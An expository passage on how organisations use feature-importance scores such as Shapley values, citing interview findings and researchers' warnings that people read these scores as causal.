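The interviews by Bhatt and colleagues give some idea of how organisations use these scores. About twenty were with data scientists who weren't yet using explanations. The main group was around thirty people, roughly a third of them executives, at about twenty organisations. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice, so they may have been more careful than most.

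Shapley values were the most common kind of importance score. Hardly any organisation showed the scores to the people its decisions affected, partly because explanations can reflect spurious correlations, which are patterns in the data with no causal basis.

One company, for example, was training models to recognise drivers' facial expressions from video. People tend to raise their cheeks when they smile, and importance scores showed that the company's detector for raised cheeks was relying on the mouth. This is a good use of importance scores because the engineers wanted to know what the model was responding to and already knew what a raised cheek was.

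Many organisations said they would be keen to use causal explanations if they were available. One chief scientist called finding causal factors "the holy grail of explainability". The paper's short discussion of causality doesn't cite Lipton, Rudin or Plumb, though the paper cites Rudin elsewhere on the demand for simpler models.

Other researchers argue that people already read the scores as showing real causes. Haufe and colleagues say that researchers often assume explanations can identify what to change in the world, such as which drugs to give in intensive care. Dillon and colleagues say businesses are tempted to assume the same. Neither group measured how often people make this mistake, and the interviews didn't either.

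But the interviews do show that organisations generally judged explanations by whether they matched what experts already believed, which makes the mistake hard to notice. At one company that works with lenders, risk analysts checked that the model used the same features a person would. An expert would question a model whose explanation suggested that bug reports keep customers, and might wrongly reject one that subtracts heel height. She would probably approve of one whose explanation suggested that advertising keeps customers, since the claim is plausible. As Dillon and colleagues point out, a company might then learn of its mistake only after spending more on advertising and seeing no rise in renewals.
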